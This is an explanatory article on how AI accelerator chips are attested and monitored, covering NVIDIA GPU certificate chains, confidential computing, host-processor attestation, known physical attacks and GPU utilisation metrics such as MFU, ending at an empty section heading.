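# Hardware attestation and runtime monitoring of AI accelerators

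## What is recorded about AI hardware, and for whom

Hardware attestation and runtime monitoring are two ways to keep track of the chips that train and run AI models. In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and firmware that someone elsewhere can check. In monitoring, software on the server reads the chip's sensors and counters during operation to track how busy and hot the chip is, how much power it draws, and how many memory errors it has corrected. The cloud companies and AI developers that operate the machines collect this data mostly to keep them working. Customers, auditors and governments can also use it as evidence of what hardware an operator has and how the operator uses it.

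### The parts of an accelerator server

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers (matrices). The best-known kind is NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google makes another, the tensor processing unit (TPU). According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a TPU contains thousands of small units that each multiply and add, with direct connections between neighbours, and it can't run ordinary programs such as a word processor. An accelerator therefore always depends on another computer, the host, which is a server with an ordinary processor and operating system. The host streams data into a queue. The TPU loads the data into its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), does the arithmetic, and puts the results in another queue for the host to collect. HBM consists of stacked memory chips in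 the same package as the accelerator, close enough to supply it with data quickly.

NVIDIA's DGX B300 server, for example, has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each and two Intel host processors that share 2 TB of ordinary memory. Switch chips link the GPUs to one another, and eight 800-gigabit-per-second network cards link them to GPUs in other servers. The server draws about 14.5 kilowatts. It also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port. An administrator can use it to reach the machine even when too few power supplies are working for the server to start.

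Two kinds of software, the driver and firmware, sit between a user's program and the GPU. The driver is part of the host's operating system. It sends the GPU its work and reads its sensors. Firmware runs on small control processors inside the GPU. Some of it is stored in flash memory on the board (NVIDIA calls this the VBIOS), and some is supplied with the driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) traces the start-up of an NVIDIA H100 and describes how the driver passes firmware to a security processor on the chip, which checks that the firmware comes from NVIDIA before letting it run.

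The same hardware record can mean different things in training and in inference. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers over many small steps, and a large job spreads each step across thousands of chips. Each chip computes its share and exchanges results with the others. Usually none can continue until the exchange is complete, so one slow chip delays them all. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Requests arrive separately and unevenly, and one chip or a small group handles each, so a fault affects only the requests on that group. A GPU that sits idle half the time is a warning sign in the middle of a training run, but in inference it may only mean that few requests are arriving, as can happen at night. The two workloads differ enough that Google now makes a separate chip for each. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*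 describes a training chip for jobs on hundreds of thousands of chips and an inference chip for quick, cheap answers, with different memory capacities and different networks between chips.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation rests on three pieces of cryptography, none of them specific to AI.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, likens the result to a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single byte of a GPU's firmware changes its hash, so a verifier can check the firmware without seeing it by comparing its hash with the manufacturer's published value. Security engineers call such a hash a "measurement", though it has nothing to do with measuring heat or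 power.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed exactly that data. NIST's *digital signature* states that a signature doesn't provide confidentiality, so signing a record doesn't hide its contents. A signature also doesn't make the contents true. If a chip signed a wrong reading from a faulty thermometer, the signature would still verify.

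The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. NIST defines a certificate as a document that binds an identifier to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority. That authority may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root that the verifier has decided to trust. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, with the key that signs the GPU's reports at the bottom and NVIDIA's own root at the top. The chain depends on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture and that only a security processor on the chip can read. Anyone who accepts a signed record from an NVIDIA GPU is therefore trusting NVIDIA both as the maker of the chip and as the authority that vouches for it.

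### One record for one GPU

An operator's database might add a row like the one below for each GPU every few seconds. The model, the device identifier and the firmware and driver versions come from a sample attestation result that Intel (2026) published for its own checking service. The other values are made up but plausible.

| Field | Example | Chip signs it, or host reports it? |
|---|---|---|
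| Chip model | GB100 (NVIDIA's Blackwell generation) | Chip signs |
| Device identifier | 8372…1204 | Chip signs |
| Board serial number | 1650924012345 | Host reports |
| Firmware (VBIOS) version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Chip signs |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Chip signs, with a gap |
| Utilisation | 97% | Host reports |
| Temperature | 66 °C | Host reports |
| Power | 910 W | Host reports |
| Clock speed | 1,800 MHz | Host reports |
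| Memory errors since the driver loaded | 3 corrected, 0 uncorrectable | Host reports |
| Job identifier | train-0417 | Host reports |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:05:10 | Host reports |

Gu and colleagues describe the GPU's own report as 64 records, each with a hash of some component, plus a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware. A verification service checks the report and issues a readable result with fields such as "GB100". NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that can appear in that result. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU: the model, the identifier, the versions, whether secure boot is on, whether the chip's debugging facilities are off, and a series of yes-or-no answers about certificates and hashes. The list does not include temperature, power, clock speed, utilisation or error counts.

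A correct driver version is good evidence about the firmware that came with the driver but weak evidence about the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer reports being surprised that verification still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver on the host. According to the reply, the GPU signs hashes of its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed in the silicon) and the firmware that the driver loaded onto it, but "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." This matters for the rest of the table because the driver is the software that reads the thermometer. The programmer concluded that the host processor's own attestation would have to cover the driver. Intel's service can combine evidence from a protected virtual machine on the host with evidence from the GPU, and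 Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone.

NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the command that prints the fields reported by the host, describes what those fields mean. The serial number matches the one on the board's printed label, but two GPUs on the same board may share it, and the signed result contains a separate identifier. To connect a signature with a particular label, a verifier needs a list from a trusted source that pairs these identifiers with serial numbers. The reported time is the host's clock when the command ran, and an administrator can set that clock to anything. Attestation avoids relying on the clock by using a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends and the chip includes in its report. The nonce shows that the report is no older than the request, but it can't be used to date a temperature reading taken an hour earlier.

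Some of the unsigned fields are harder to tamper with than others. An administrator can use a single command to reset the count of memory errors since the driver last loaded. The GPU also keeps a lifetime count, which the same command can't clear on NVIDIA's Ampere and later generations. But software on the host still has to read and record that count, and an operator with full control of the host can change it before the software records it.

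The job identifier is the field with the least evidence to support it. A GPU does not track jobs. The driver can list the processes using the chip, and the operator's scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, supplies the job's name. Operators match the two by machine and time. Somebody can type any name, so a job called "train-0417" could be anything. Yet this is the only field in the record that connects the chip with a purpose, so it is probably the one an outsider would most want signed.

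An engineer checking the temperature of a GPU in their own cluster doesn't need a signed reading, because nobody involved gains from a false number. Whether a reading is signed begins to matter when the reader and the operator are different parties with different interests.

### Attestation, telemetry and profiling

NVIDIA defines attestation as the cryptographic verification of claims about hardware and software. The general vocabulary comes from a document of the internet's main standards body, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. An attester (here the GPU) produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against reference values, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a customer who checks a rented GPU with their own software is both verifier and relying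 party. Network cards and the switch chips that link GPUs can also be attesters, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers both.

NVIDIA also presents attestation as confirmation that systems are "operating as intended", but its own list of claims supports only "authentic" and "unmodified". A GPU with failing memory or blocked airflow can pass every check on that list.

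Telemetry fills that gap with regular readings from running hardware, including all the sensor and counter fields in the table. When set to repeat, nvidia-smi takes new readings every five seconds by default, whereas Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for large numbers of GPUs, checks attestation once a day or on demand. A passed attestation check is evidence only about the time it ran. Telemetry covers the hours between checks, but it is unsigned. It is also available on far more hardware. nvidia-smi works on data-centre GPUs going back more than a decade, while Intel's service supports attestation only for the Hopper and Blackwell generations.

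Telemetry shows how hard a chip is working but reveals little about the program it is running. A profiler records which routines ran on the GPU, in what order, for how long, and how much data each moved to and from memory. Profiling usually slows the job down and fills a disk quickly, so engineers tend to switch it on for a few steps of a training run, when telemetry has shown that something is slow and they want to know why. A profile also reveals a lot about how a model works, which is one reason a developer might give an auditor a temperature log but refuse to share a profile.

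### Who reads the records

The engineers who keep clusters running read these records most often, and manufacturers design most of the records for them. NVIDIA's list of what to watch covers power, temperature, performance, hardware errors, and whether every machine has the same drivers, firmware and settings. In a training job, the engineer's task is to find one bad GPU among thousands before it holds up the rest. NVIDIA warns in its announcement of Fleet Intelligence that a single hotspot or misconfigured driver can slow jobs and cause an operator to miss its service commitments. Attestation is useful to engineers mainly for taking inventory, for example to learn that forty machines missed a firmware update.

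A customer who has paid for a certain chip sees only a virtual machine. The software there reports a Blackwell GPU, but the cloud provider controls the layer underneath. A signature is useful to this customer because it shows that a genuine GPU of the right model, with genuine firmware, answered the customer's own nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related case in which the owner of a confidential AI model releases the decryption key to a device only after the device has passed attestation. The signature does not show whether the chip then runs at full speed, so the customer needs telemetry to check that.

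Developers who document a model want to know how many GPUs of each type they used, for how many hours, and perhaps how much energy that took. Job identifiers and times matter more to them than sensor readings. Because they are reading their own records, incomplete records are a bigger concern than forged ones. Even if every entry is accurate, a total that leaves out failed runs and early experiments can fall well short of the compute that went into the model.

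A government checking whether an operator follows a rule has the least reason to trust the operator's own account. It may want to know whether exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be, or whether a training run exceeded a legal limit on compute. A signed record can help show that a particular chip exists, is genuine and responded on a certain day. The government has to infer how much work the chip did, and for what purpose, from utilisation, power, job identifiers and times, all of which reach it through software that the operator controls.

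## How a chip proves its model and firmware

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for customers who want to process secret data on somebody else's servers. It is part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data and code as they move between chips so that the cloud provider can't read them. Before sending anything secret, the customer needs evidence that the chip is a real NVIDIA GPU with its protections on. The customer already knows what program it is running, which helps explain why the signed report doesn't identify the program. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, describe in a conference abstract how the company is extending attestation to other uses, including the daily integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence.

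### The fused key and the start-up sequence

Each NVIDIA GPU has a different secret key, which NVIDIA calls the device identity key. A counterfeiter who copies a genuine GPU's certificate can't produce signatures that match the certificate without that GPU's key.

The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key rather than its device identity key. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU computes the attestation key pair at start-up by mixing its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Because the attestation key depends on those hashes, the same chip with different firmware gets a different key, and altered firmware can't keep signing with the original firmware's key.

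Each stage of the start-up checks the next stage before running it, because altered firmware that computed its own hash could report the hash of the original. The sequence begins with code in read-only memory on the chip. It then passes through three small processors on the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip's resources, and SEC2, which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. Some servers also have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that independently checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware.

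The GPU System Processor's firmware ships with the driver. The driver places it in ordinary memory, where other software could tamper with it, and sends the firmware's location, hashes and signature to the Foundation Security Processor. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of the firmware onto the chip and starts it only after verifying NVIDIA's signature. That part then loads and checks the rest. A tampered driver can therefore withhold firmware but can't substitute its own. This is consistent with the forum report of a modified driver that passed attestation, since that driver could still have delivered genuine firmware.

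Secure boot refuses to run firmware without a valid signature, while measured boot records a hash of whatever firmware ran. NVIDIA's GPUs do both. Secure boot alone could accept a three-year-old release with a known flaw, because its NVIDIA signature may still be valid. A verifier can identify such a release from the recorded hash and version number. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the hardware also blocks any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

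### The request and the signed report

In confidential mode, the customer works in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host processor encrypts so that the rest of the server can't read it. The provider assigns one or more whole GPUs to this virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside it instead of in the host's operating system. When the driver loads, it opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that computer components use to authenticate one another. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Diffie-Hellman exchange at this stage, which lets the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret over a connection that others can read. The driver and the GPU derive all the keys for their later traffic from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for an H100.

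The verifier is usually a program in the same virtual machine. It generates a nonce, which in Intel's client is 32 bytes long, so a repeat is practically impossible. It also collects the five certificates in the GPU's chain, two from the GPU and three from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and checks the signatures using its own stored copy.

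A genuine certificate can stop being trustworthy, for example if somebody extracts the key from a chip. The verifier therefore uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask an NVIDIA service whether each certificate has been revoked. These queries have their own nonce, so that nobody can replay an answer from before a revocation. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain doesn't expire until 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way for NVIDIA to withdraw trust from the chip. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result.

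Once the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. The GPU returns its hashes, its version details and the nonce, all signed with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the nonce with the one it sent, so a report that an operator recorded before selling the GPU would fail.

### Comparison with reference values

A valid signature shows that a genuine GPU produced the hashes, but not whether the hashes are correct. To check them, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) for each from NVIDIA. Each RIM lists the acceptable hashes, or "golden measurements", and has its own signature and certificate chain. The verifier confirms that the two RIMs don't cover any of the same records, then compares the GPU's hashes with the lists. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in its expected state.

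The comparison detects altered firmware better than it detects old firmware. Because the verifier picks the reference file by the version in the report, an old but genuine release can match its own file. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollbacks to an earlier version among the threats that confidential mode is meant to counter. Even so, a verifier who needs a particular security fix should set a minimum version and not rely on the match alone. NVIDIA can also retire a release by revoking the certificate behind its reference file. These certificates also expire, in late 2027 in Intel's sample.

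A matching hash shows that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA published. It doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws, and outsiders can't read most of the code because it is closed-source.

### The token and what each claim rules out

A customer can run all these checks on its own machine or send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS runs the checks and returns a token, a short text file in a standard format, signed by NVIDIA. The recipient can check that one signature without handling certificates and reference files. For a request that covers several GPUs, the token contains an overall pass or fail and a hash of each GPU's detailed results, so nobody can later swap one GPU's details for another's.

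The table lists the main entries in the detailed results that NVIDIA documents.

| Entry | Good result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid and not revoked | A counterfeit chip, or a genuine one that NVIDIA has disowned |
| Report signature | Verified | A forged report, or changes to a genuine one |
| Nonce | Match | A replay of an old report |
| Firmware identifier in the certificate | Matches the report | A certificate that belongs to different firmware |
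| Measurement result | Success | Altered firmware or settings |
| VBIOS and driver versions | At or above the verifier's minimum | Old firmware with known flaws |
| Secure boot | On | A GPU that could have started unsigned firmware |
| Debug status | Disabled | A GPU open to inspection through debugging tools |
| Hardware model | The expected model | An older or cheaper NVIDIA GPU sold as a newer one |
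| Device identifier | On the verifier's list | A different GPU of the same model |

The last two rows and the row on versions depend on the verifier having expected values to compare with. The token contains a model name and a long number, and NVIDIA's service has no information about which GPU the customer bought. A customer whose policy checks only the overall result could accept the wrong model, or firmware two years out of date.

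NVIDIA's documentation also describes a check on the chip's generation that passes for "AMPERE or HOPPER". Intel's sample shows the same check passing for two Blackwell GPUs, so the description is probably out of date.

An operator can skip all of these checks. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's more exact release notes (2025), the driver in full confidential mode blocks work until either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag on the GPU. This is reasonable when users are protecting their own secrets, since those who skip the check harm only themselves. But an outside auditor can't treat a working GPU as evidence that it passed attestation.

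### Why the host processor has to attest too

Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted execution environment. The driver, the verifier and the customer's unencrypted data are all in the virtual machine on the host processor. If the cloud provider could read or alter that virtual machine, it could take the data before it reached the GPU, or change the verifier so that it always reported success.

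Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are server processor features that isolate a virtual machine from the provider's software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and signs a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that this signature is necessary even though the processor enforces the isolation, because the provider's software creates the virtual machine. A customer therefore can't trust the virtual machine's contents, or its check of the GPU, until the processor has attested to those contents. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters, accordingly treats the host processor as the trust anchor and uses the GPU's evidence to confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode.

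The processor's signature can also cover the driver, if the driver is part of the software image that the processor hashes at launch. A modified driver then changes the hash. NVIDIA can't supply the correct hash, because the customer or a software supplier assembled the image, so the customer needs to keep its own reference value and update it with every new version of the image.

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, combines the two kinds of evidence. A client program collects a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and puts NVIDIA's answer inside its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is slow or down, Intel issues no token. An operator can avoid the forwarding by installing a local verifier, but Intel notes that the verifier still needs reference values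 and certificate status from NVIDIA. The customer therefore gets a second company's signature but still depends just as much on NVIDIA for the facts about the GPU.

### Servers with several GPUs

A large model doesn't fit in one GPU, so attesting a single GPU is of limited use for serious AI work. Confidential computing can now cover more than one GPU, though older papers describe it as limited to one. Gu and colleagues could assign only one H100 from their eight-GPU server to a confidential virtual machine. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed a limit of one GPU per virtual machine for Blackwell, but called it temporary. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its current container software list single- and multi-GPU support for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, and the notes for the next version add the B300. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request.

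The older Hopper generation has a separate mode, Protected PCIe, that puts all eight GPUs of a server and the four switch chips between them inside one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the host processor and the GPUs, but to improve performance, NVIDIA chose not to encrypt traffic between the GPUs. The customer's data therefore passes through the switches unencrypted, so the customer has to trust them too. Attestation in this mode covers both the switches and the GPUs. Blackwell hardware encrypts traffic between GPUs as well.

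In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight B200s. They ran each workload on the same machine and disks, once with the mode on and once with it off. Serving a model of 229 billion parameters was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Badly configured software raised the slowdown to 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypting the exchanges between GPUs. If the same loss held for a training job on 10,000 GPUs, it would equal the work of 1,000 to 1,300 of them, and a developer not required to attest would need a strong reason to accept that.

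It is unknown whether the loss holds at that scale, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder in confidential mode. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list direct transfers between GPU memory and network cards as incompatible with the mode, and large training clusters rely heavily on such transfers. Attesting a 10,000-GPU job would also take 1,250 requests, at eight GPUs per request. The results would show that all 10,000 GPUs were genuine and had correct firmware, but not that they were working on the same job.

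For larger groups of GPUs, NVIDIA extends protection from the server to the rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Attesting such a rack as one trusted system is a separate challenge, according to Nertney and Gilson. One problem they list is how to bind separate components together so that nobody can relay or substitute them. Signed reports from 72 GPUs show that 72 genuine GPUs exist, but not that they are in the same rack. An operator could in principle pass the verifier's request to a genuine GPU in another rack and return its answer. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence of which parts connect to which. NVIDIA's token already has an optional entry for the physical links between a GPU and its switches, which could help provide that evidence inside a server.

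### Switches, network cards and other makers' chips

Data in a training job also passes through network cards, which have their own firmware. NVIDIA supports attestation on its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, its BlueField-3 network card (which has its own processors) and its NVLink 6 switch chip. These devices use SPDM, as the GPUs do, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for them in a standard format so that customers can write their own verifiers. A complete check of a cluster would cover host processors, GPUs, switches and network cards, with separate reference values for each kind of device.

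Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct GPUs fall outside NVIDIA's system, because its certificates authenticate only NVIDIA devices. All makers can build on the open standards SPDM and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a confidential virtual machine admit an accelerator or other device. But each maker has to supply its own device keys, certificates and, above all, reference values. A verifier with chips from several makers therefore needs a separate chain of trust for each, and may also have to reconcile different lists of claims. Nertney and Gilson complain of inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

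The strength of a chip maker's certificate as evidence also depends on who operates the chip. NVIDIA and AMD sell most of their chips to other companies, so the maker that vouches for a chip is usually not its operator. Google and AWS run most of their own accelerators in their own data centres. A certificate from Google for a TPU in a Google data centre would therefore be the operator's statement about its own hardware. This may be enough for a cloud customer who already trusts Google to run the service, but it would be much weaker evidence for a government checking on Google.

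### What a passed check leaves out

In NVIDIA's documentation, "runtime measurements" are hashes from the running GPU, which the main comparison checks against the hashes in the reference file. These measurements do not show how long the GPU has run. A GPU that spent the past month at full load and a new one can give identical reports, apart from the device identifier and the nonce.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't show how busy the chip was or what model it trained, because the GPU hashes only its firmware and settings, not the customer's programs or data. The host processor's report comes closer, because its hash covers the software that the virtual machine started with, which might include a training program. But the same training program can train many different models, and a virtual machine can load new software after it starts. Some researchers want to supply the missing information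 with signed records of the workload itself. *PAL*M*, for example, proposes attestation for properties of large models.

The vendor's attestation also omits the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) criticises this omission and adds that the vendor's method works only on data-centre chips and requires trust in the vendor's keys. It proposes identifying a GPU by small timing differences in its memory instead, without a vendor key.

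Repeated checks give only a little evidence about what happens between them. Two passed checks a day apart show that the same chip was genuine both times, but it could have been idle or in another machine in between. A customer in confidential mode has somewhat better evidence, because the firmware can't change without a reset, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur a reset destroys the session keys. As long as the customer's encrypted session with the GPU continues, the firmware that passed the check should still be in place. An auditor outside the virtual machine lacks this evidence because they have no such session.

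Confidential mode also hides some of the telemetry that could fill these gaps. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it turns off the GPU's detailed performance counters, because somebody could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. It also limits the server's management controller to anonymous readings of the card's health. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still ran but no longer recorded activity on the GPU. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and restores the counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so an auditor can't currently get a detailed profile and a passed confidential-mode check from the same GPU at the same time. This design is good for customers, whose secrets the counters could leak to the provider, but it denies auditors some of the best evidence of what the chip was used for.

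### A largely closed design

NVIDIA has published overviews of its confidential computing system but few details, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct much of it from the outside for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, first circulated in 2025. They added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some basic questions remained open. For example, NVIDIA assigns attestation to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The discrepancy has little effect on security, since both are inside the protected part of the chip, but it shows how little outsiders can confirm about the component everything else depends on.

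Gu and colleagues tested how much of an H100 GPU the host can still see in confidential mode. They read all 16 megabytes of the address range through which the host normally controls the GPU, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the roughly four million reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. This is good evidence that the barrier between the host and the GPU works. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 locations do, and the researchers call on the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

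They also found leaks in the traffic between the driver and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but much of the surrounding information was not, so somebody in control of the host could see what kinds of operation were running and might be able to interfere with their order. The researchers couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because its software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings lets anyone forge a GPU's signature, since they concern the protection of data after attestation has passed. The tests used an H100 with 2024 and early 2025 drivers, and the results may not all apply to Blackwell, where the start-up sequence seems to have changed.

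### Attacks with physical access

The most serious known weakness is in the host processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected virtual machines of current Intel and AMD server processors that requires physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack can extract private signing keys, and that there was no evidence of anyone using it outside research. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers say it also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the host processor as its trust anchor.

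Both processor makers replied that they don't promise their products will resist such attacks. Intel's advisory, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations. NVIDIA's white paper similarly puts "basic" physical attacks in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope.

The published attack went through the host processor rather than the GPU's fused key. Gu and colleagues judge that physically opening a modern GPU package would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Evidence that a genuine GPU signed a report is therefore likely to be more reliable than evidence about its host machine, such as which virtual machine the GPU serves or whether the workload is protected.

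How much this matters depends on who the verifier is worried about. A cloud customer mostly fears remote intruders and curious administrators, and a large provider can keep strangers away from its servers. But when a government is checking on an operator, the operator owns the building and has time to open any server in it, so the government would need some physical safeguard, such as tamper-evident enclosures or inspections, in addition to a signature from the host processor.

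## Measuring utilisation

"GPU utilisation" can refer to at least five different measurements, which can range from almost zero to 100% for the same chip at the same moment. The 97% in the earlier sample record is the kind of figure nvidia-smi prints, which is the most common of these measurements and the least informative.

### What the counters measure

A program runs on a GPU as a series of kernels, short routines that the host launches one after another. The GPU divides each kernel among its processor cores, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2020, has 108 SMs, and an H100 has 132. Each SM runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. It also contains tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix multiplication. The tensor cores of one H100 SM can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, against 256 32-bit operations for its general-purpose circuits,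 according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the arithmetic of an AI model therefore happens in the tensor cores.

nvidia-smi gets its figure from NVML, NVIDIA's software library for reading GPU sensors and counters. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running. A kernel on one SM counts as much as a kernel on all of them. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization*, a function in a widely used library for building AI models, returns the same number. A developer's log and an operator's log can therefore agree without either showing how much work the GPU did.

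NVML's "memory utilisation" is the share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, not the share of memory in use. If a model fills 90% of the memory but is waiting for requests, memory utilisation is zero.

DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for monitoring many GPUs, has finer measurements, defined in NVIDIA's *Profiling*. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) compares the two tools on an A100 by running a kernel that only loops and varying the number of SMs it uses. The last column of the table gives the readings the definitions imply when the loop occupies a single SM.

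| Measurement | Definition | Loop on one SM of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation (NVML) | Share of time in which any kernel was running | 100% |
| SM activity (DCGM) | Share of time in which an SM had at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | 0.9% |
| SM occupancy (DCGM) | Warps present on the SMs, as a share of the most they can hold | 0.9% at most |
| Tensor activity (DCGM) | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | 0% |
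| Memory-bandwidth use (DCGM) | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from GPU memory | About 0% |

SM activity measures utilisation much better than the NVML figure does, but a warp that is waiting for data still counts as active. NVIDIA advises that a value of 80% or more is necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU, and that a value below 50% probably indicates ineffective use. The value is also an average over both SMs and time, so a reading of 20% could come from a fifth of the SMs being active constantly or from all of them being active a fifth of the time.

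Occupancy is harder to interpret, because a kernel that uses a lot of an SM's fast storage leaves room for only a few warps. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that averaged 7.6 warps per SM. That is 12% of the 64 warps an SM can hold, but 95% of the eight that fit given this kernel's storage needs. Low occupancy is therefore weak evidence of waste. Memory-bandwidth use has a practical maximum of about 80%, so a reading of 75% means the bandwidth is almost saturated.

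Sheinberg and colleagues measured SM activity on a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in 2024. Half of the 7,399 jobs averaged below 5%, and the cluster-wide average was 29%. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8% of the reserved GPU time. Most of the jobs were small scientific ones on a single GPU, so these percentages are a poor guide to an AI developer's cluster. They do show that GPU-hours measure how long somebody reserved a chip, which can be very different from how much work the chip did.

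Operators of Hopper and later GPUs can get some of the finer figures without DCGM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) describes an NVML extension that provides SM utilisation and occupancy.

### Model FLOPs utilisation

None of these counters shows how fast a model is training. For that, developers use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which compares the arithmetic that the model needs with the most that the hardware could do in the same time:

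$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 6 as 2 × 3. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates the adjustment to the parameters. Together, the two passes take about three times as many operations as the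 forward pass alone, or six per parameter for each token.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1,000 H100s at 952,000 tokens per second. The useful arithmetic is 6 × 70 billion × 952,000, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 400 teraFLOP/s for each GPU (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations). The H100's peak for 16-bit numbers is about 989 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU is 400 ÷ 989, or about 40%.

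Pedersen and colleagues derive the 989 teraFLOP/s peak by multiplying 132 SMs by 4,096 operations per cycle and 1,830 million cycles per second. The rest of the SM can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but the tensor cores can't in this number format. Using the higher clock speed would give a peak of 1,070 teraFLOP/s and an MFU of 37% for the same job.

Data sheets also list a higher peak for "sparse" arithmetic, in which half the numbers, in certain positions, are zero and the chip skips them. Siavashi and colleagues give 835 teraFLOP/s dense and 1,671 sparse for the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100. Ordinary training is dense, so dividing by the sparse figure would wrongly halve the MFU.

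### Why MFU figures are hard to compare

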